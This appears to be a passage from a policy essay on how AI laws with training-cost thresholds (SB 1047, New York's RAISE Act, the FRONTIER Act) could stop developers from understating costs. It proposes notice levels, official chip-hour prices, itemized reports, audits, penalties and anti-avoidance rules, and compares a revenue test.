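SB 1047 gave developers above the threshold a reason to understate their costs too. It capped fines for the most serious violations at 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a later violation. Lowering the calculated cost from $140 million to $105 million would have cut the maximum first fine from $14 million to $10.5 million. The penalty clause didn't require courts to accept the developer's assessment, so a court could have calculated the cost itself, but it would have needed the developer's records.

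### What New York removed before passing the bill

An earlier version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's print A, required a yearly independent audit, protected employees who reported serious risks, and imposed duties on some developers before they began training. Print B, the version that passed, has none of these three provisions.

The New York State Senate's print B of the RAISE Act doesn't require an annual audit, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still lists one among the act's requirements.

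Print A's audit would not have helped much with checking costs, since it only examined compliance with the safety duties. Losing the pre-training rule matters more. That rule applied to anyone who "sets out to train" a frontier model that would make them a large developer if completed as planned. Before training, they had to write a shorter version of the safety protocol and send a redacted copy to the state's homeland security division.

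SB 1047 would have given California similar notice by requiring developers to send the attorney general a redacted protocol before starting to train a covered model. If a developer had planned a $120 million run, filed its protocol, and later announced that the run had cost only $97 million, the state would have known whom to ask about the difference.

Neither rule works if the developer's planned cost is $97 million. The developer files nothing, and if the cost overruns to $104 million, the state still has no notice. A rule on planned training helps only if it applies well below the threshold.

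### Information from cloud companies, employees and owners

SB 1047's rule for operators of large computing clusters partly avoided the circularity. The operator's checks began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, whether or not the customer thought it was training one. The rule covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, a customer would have needed all of the smallest such cluster for about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations.

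The bill required the operator to repeat its checks each time a customer used that much computing, and to keep the customer's internet addresses and the time of each access. These records would have helped the attorney general find an unreported run, but the operator didn't have to keep chip-hours or prices. The requirements also covered only customers, so they would have produced no records on developers that train on their own chips.

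Employees know about those runs. SB 1047 would have protected an employee who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model wasn't covered and the employer had broken no law. But the ban on retaliation would have applied only to developers of covered models and their contractors. Employees at a company with one covered model would have been protected if they reported an uncovered one, but the ban wouldn't have applied to a company whose only large model cost $97 million.

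An engineer who suspected that the $97 million was really $104 million would therefore have taken a risk by reporting it. The bill would have protected the report only if the engineer was right, because otherwise the model would not have been covered. California's general whistleblower law, however, protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation.

Michigan's whistleblower protection is narrower. It covers reports of a "critical risk", and a false cost figure isn't obviously one. The civil fine for violating it is at most $500, although an employee can also sue for damages and reinstatement.

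New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. Attorney General Letitia James's office has a portal where tech workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A portal makes it easier to report a false figure but doesn't protect the person reporting it.

The amended act requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners. Under the New York State Senate's text, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more.

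The statement could help the state find affiliates whose revenue it should add, but only indirectly, because it lists a developer's owners and not the other companies they control. Also, only developers that are already "large" have to file it, which creates the same circularity.

The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list may be useful because a competitor or journalist can notice that a well-known company is missing.

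### Eight rules that would work together

A law with a training-cost threshold could close most of these gaps with the following rules.

| Rule | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
| Notice from developers approaching the threshold | The regulator doesn't know whom to ask |
| Official price table | The developer can choose a favourable market price |
| Itemized cost report | The developer can leave out activities without saying so |
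| Record retention | The evidence may be gone when somebody asks for it |
| Officer's signed statement | Nobody is personally responsible for the figure |
| Auditor access to ledgers and logs | The auditor sees only safety documents |
| Penalties for false figures | A false cost figure breaks no rule of its own |
| Anti-avoidance clause | The developer can divide one job into several on paper |

The law could require developers to give notice when a training run's cost reaches $50 million, half the $100 million threshold. A developer whose run costs $104 million might get the reported figure below $100 million with one generous assumption. Even three assumptions that each took off 15 percent would leave the figure at about $64 million, which would still require notice. To avoid giving notice, the developer would have to understate the cost by more than half, which is much harder to do by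 accident or defend as reasonable.

If the law also has an operations test, a simpler option is to require any developer that exceeds 10^26 operations but considers itself exempt because of cost to say so and file its calculation. At late-2026 prices, these would mostly be developers using 8-bit arithmetic, so the regulator would receive few filings.

Each month, the regulator would publish one price per chip-hour for each common chip, so nobody would have to argue about which price index to use. It would also say which price to use for chips that nobody rents out. If the published price were $2.30 for the month in which training began, the 45 million chip-hours in the auditor's example would cost $103.5 million.

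The official price might be a bit too high or too low, but every developer would use the same one, much as US taxpayers can use an official rate per mile for business driving. The law would still have to specify which month's price applies to a run spread over several months or stages.

**The itemized report.** Casper and colleagues want developers to explain every estimate and exemption in a report that an auditor can check. They compare this to financial reporting, where having to file makes companies more careful as well as helping the government spot problems. For the $90 million model, part of the report might look like this:

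| Activity | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Developer's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 45 million | $90 million | Counted |
| Writing training data | 8 million | $16 million | Left out as data preparation |
| Failed run | 3 million | $6 million | Left out because the final model doesn't use it |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | 1 million | $2 million | Left out as safety work |
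| Answers bought from another company's model | Unknown | $1 million, from the invoice | Left out as a purchase |

The developer still reports $90 million, but the regulator can now see another $25 million that the developer left out. It can also see that the training data alone would put the cost over the threshold, at $106 million, while all the other omitted items together would bring it to only $99 million.

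The report doesn't settle whether the law counts the training data. Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification that the safety work reduced risk without making the model more capable. They acknowledge that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that later helps a particular model.

**Records.** The three texts generally require developers to keep safety documents for about five years, or for five years after a model is retired. The longer period would suit cost records, because a developer may return to an old base model and train it further. If the law uses a lifetime cost total, as New York's did in 2025, the developer would have to keep at least a summary of each run indefinitely.

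Besides invoices and scheduler logs, the developer would keep the training settings and some of its checkpoints. Storing the checkpoints would cost little compared with a $90 million training run. For a model with 250 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, the weights in one checkpoint take up about 500 gigabytes. A hundred checkpoints would need about 50 terabytes, or a few times that if the developer also kept everything needed to resume training.

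SB 1047's signed compliance statement is a good model for a signed statement of training cost, even though it was about safety. The officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed and which outsiders they had relied on. A cost statement could include the same details, probably from the chief financial officer. If the figure later proved false, that officer would have trouble claiming that nobody had looked at it.

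**Auditor access.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) has the strongest access rule of these texts. The bill entitles auditors of large developers to records, staff, systems and unredacted documents, and prohibits paying them according to their findings. But the auditors' access covers only what they need to check whether the developer has followed its safety framework, so a developer could refuse to show them its spending ledgers.

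A cost audit also needs people with different skills. Michigan's bill requires expertise in corporate compliance and the safety of AI models, but someone checking a training cost would need to understand accounts and scheduler logs.

**Penalties.** The ban on false figures should apply to everyone who files a figure, including developers below the threshold. The existing penalties for false information in disclosure statements are small. Under New York's amended act, companies with more than $500 million in revenue face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The FRONTIER Act's penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which companies of that size are more likely to notice.

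SB 1047's percentage method would be a poor choice here unless the regulator calculated the cost itself. A fixed maximum penalty avoids rewarding the developer for reporting a low cost. The law should also treat a careless error that the developer corrects promptly much more leniently than a deliberate misstatement.

### Two American rules against avoiding a threshold

Even accurate reports won't stop a developer from splitting one training job into two that each cost $60 million. US law has dealt with similar behaviour in banking and in mergers.

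Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the federal government. Splitting up a transaction to evade that report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money was earned legally. Someone who sells a boat for $27,000 in cash and deposits $9,000 on each of three days commits a crime if they did it to avoid the report, but not if they had an ordinary reason.

Prosecutors have to prove that the person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it. People rarely admit this, so prosecutors usually rely on the pattern of deposits. Signs include amounts just under $10,000, visits to several branches on one day, and a deposit reduced after a teller mentions the report. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove the person knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year.

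Companies must notify the government before completing a merger or acquisition above a certain size. If they use a transaction or other device to avoid this filing, the government ignores it and applies the law to the substance of the deal.

For example, suppose two companies want to form a large joint venture. One creates an almost empty subsidiary and sells half of it to the other for a token amount. Both then put in most of the money through steps that wouldn't require a filing if taken separately. The government can treat the whole sequence as the formation of a joint venture. The companies can then face daily fines for failing to file, although the arrangement isn't a crime in itself.

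The merger rule is a better model for training costs. A law could require the regulator to disregard a step when calculating the cost if the developer took it mainly to stay below the threshold and it didn't reduce the computing behind the model. If a parent company and its subsidiary split a $120 million run for that purpose, the regulator would count the full $120 million.

The condition about computing matters because a developer can also get under the threshold by training less. If it uses 10 percent less data and cuts a $104 million run to $94 million, the regulator has no hidden $104 million run to count. A clause that covered this case would in effect forbid companies from planning around the law at all, which would be unreasonable.

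Purpose would still be hard to prove. The most revealing document might be a lawyer's memo about the threshold, which attorney-client privilege would often keep from the regulator. Engineers' plans and emails would be easier to get. A plan that changed from one continuous run to several in the week someone calculated the cost would be strong evidence.

The law could make this easier by presuming that two stages of training count together if they took place within a year and together cost more than $100 million. The regulator would add their costs unless the developer showed an ordinary business or technical reason for treating them separately. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the records.

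Such clauses can also harm people who weren't trying to evade the law. Under the banking rule, the US tax agency seized money from some small businesses that had innocent reasons for making deposits below $10,000. After criticism, it said in 2014 that it would generally stop doing this when the money came from a legal source. Adding together the costs of two training runs is a much milder response, and the developer could challenge it before paying anything.

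### Staff, secrecy and smaller companies

Enforcing these rules would take skilled people, and New York is only now hiring them. Spangler reports that on September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office, a deputy director who had headed compliance at an AI security company. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17, about six weeks before the amended act takes effect, and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

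An office of that size couldn't reconstruct many training runs itself. It could review reports from private auditors whom the developers pay, and investigate when the numbers are inconsistent. A common worry is that auditors go easy on their clients. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial ties between auditors and developers would help, though an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being rehired.

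New York charges large frontier developers for the cost of its oversight office. Under a cost threshold, much of the office's work would be checking companies that say they are below it, and those companies wouldn't pay. The state could fix this by charging them a small filing fee, or it could accept that the larger companies subsidize the checks.

A cost audit wouldn't be very expensive compared with the training. If it took 1,500 hours at $400 an hour, it would cost $600,000, or 0.6 percent of a $100 million run. Preparing the records could cost more than that the first time, especially if teams had run jobs without labelling them.

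Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A competitor could learn a lot about how a developer works from its chip-hours, model size and amount of training data. The regulator should therefore keep the itemized report confidential and publish only whether the model is covered. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site and lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. These limits seem workable for ledgers, but auditors must be able to run calculations on millions of lines of scheduler logs.

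If the law uses an official table of published prices, the auditor has to confirm the chip-hours but doesn't need to know what discount the developer negotiated, so the discount can stay secret.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If several states want the same cost report, they could share it through that platform too. A state could then notice if a developer had given another state a different figure.

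Most small companies would have nothing to file, because a startup that spends $5 million on training is far below the $50 million notice level. For companies just above that level, a one-page notice giving the chips, chip-hours, dates and total operations would be enough. The law could require the itemized report and signature from $80 million, and a full audit only when the total cost is close to the threshold or the figures conflict. The exact levels are a matter of judgment, because lower levels catch more errors but make more companies do paperwork for a law that doesn't apply to them.

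### Is revenue easier to check?

New York avoided most of this work by switching to a test of $500 million in gross revenue for the previous calendar year. Outside accountants often check a company's revenue already, and developers have less reason to understate revenue than training costs. A developer that reports $480 million to New York has to explain that figure to investors, who want revenue to be high. Few people outside the company need to know what one model cost to train, so reporting a low training cost causes the developer little trouble elsewhere.

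Revenue can still be disputed near the threshold. Suppose a developer earns $420 million directly, and customers pay another $100 million for its models through a cloud company that keeps $30 million. The developer's revenue is $520 million if the cloud company's share counts and $490 million if it doesn't. "Gross" suggests the higher figure, but the act doesn't define the term.

| Quantity | Existing records | Likely disputes | What it misses |
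|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost of one model | Invoices and logs, but usually no official total | Prices, activities and stages | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Development spending over 36 months | Payment ledgers | How to divide shared costs | Computing that the developer got free |
| Annual revenue | Tax returns and financial statements | Sales through partners, and which companies are affiliates | Well-funded developers with few sales |

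The FRONTIER Act's spending total is harder to check than revenue, even though both come from company accounts. Because the total doesn't depend on how a company books its expenses, an auditor can't copy it from the financial statements. They have to review the payments and decide which ones were for AI development.

A more serious problem is that a revenue threshold may not cover a developer until long after it has trained an expensive model. A developer could spend $2 billion on training in 2026, earn $300 million that year and $3 billion the next. It would become "large" in New York only in January 2028, perhaps more than a year after it finished its model. A $100 million cost threshold would have covered the company by the time it finished training.

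In the meantime, the developer would have a few duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, because its model exceeds 10^26 operations. But the attorney general's civil penalties in the amended act apply only to large frontier developers, so it isn't clear what would happen if the developer ignored those duties.

A revenue test doesn't remove the circularity either. A private company that puts its revenue at $480 million doesn't have to register or file a disclosure statement. The state can check that figure more easily than a training cost, but first it has to know that the company has trained a frontier model.

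A law could use both a revenue test and a training-cost test, and cover a developer that meets either one. The revenue test would cover the largest companies without the regulator having to examine their training costs. The regulator could reserve cost audits for developers with less than $500 million in revenue that have trained, or are planning to train, a model near the cost threshold. There are probably few such developers.
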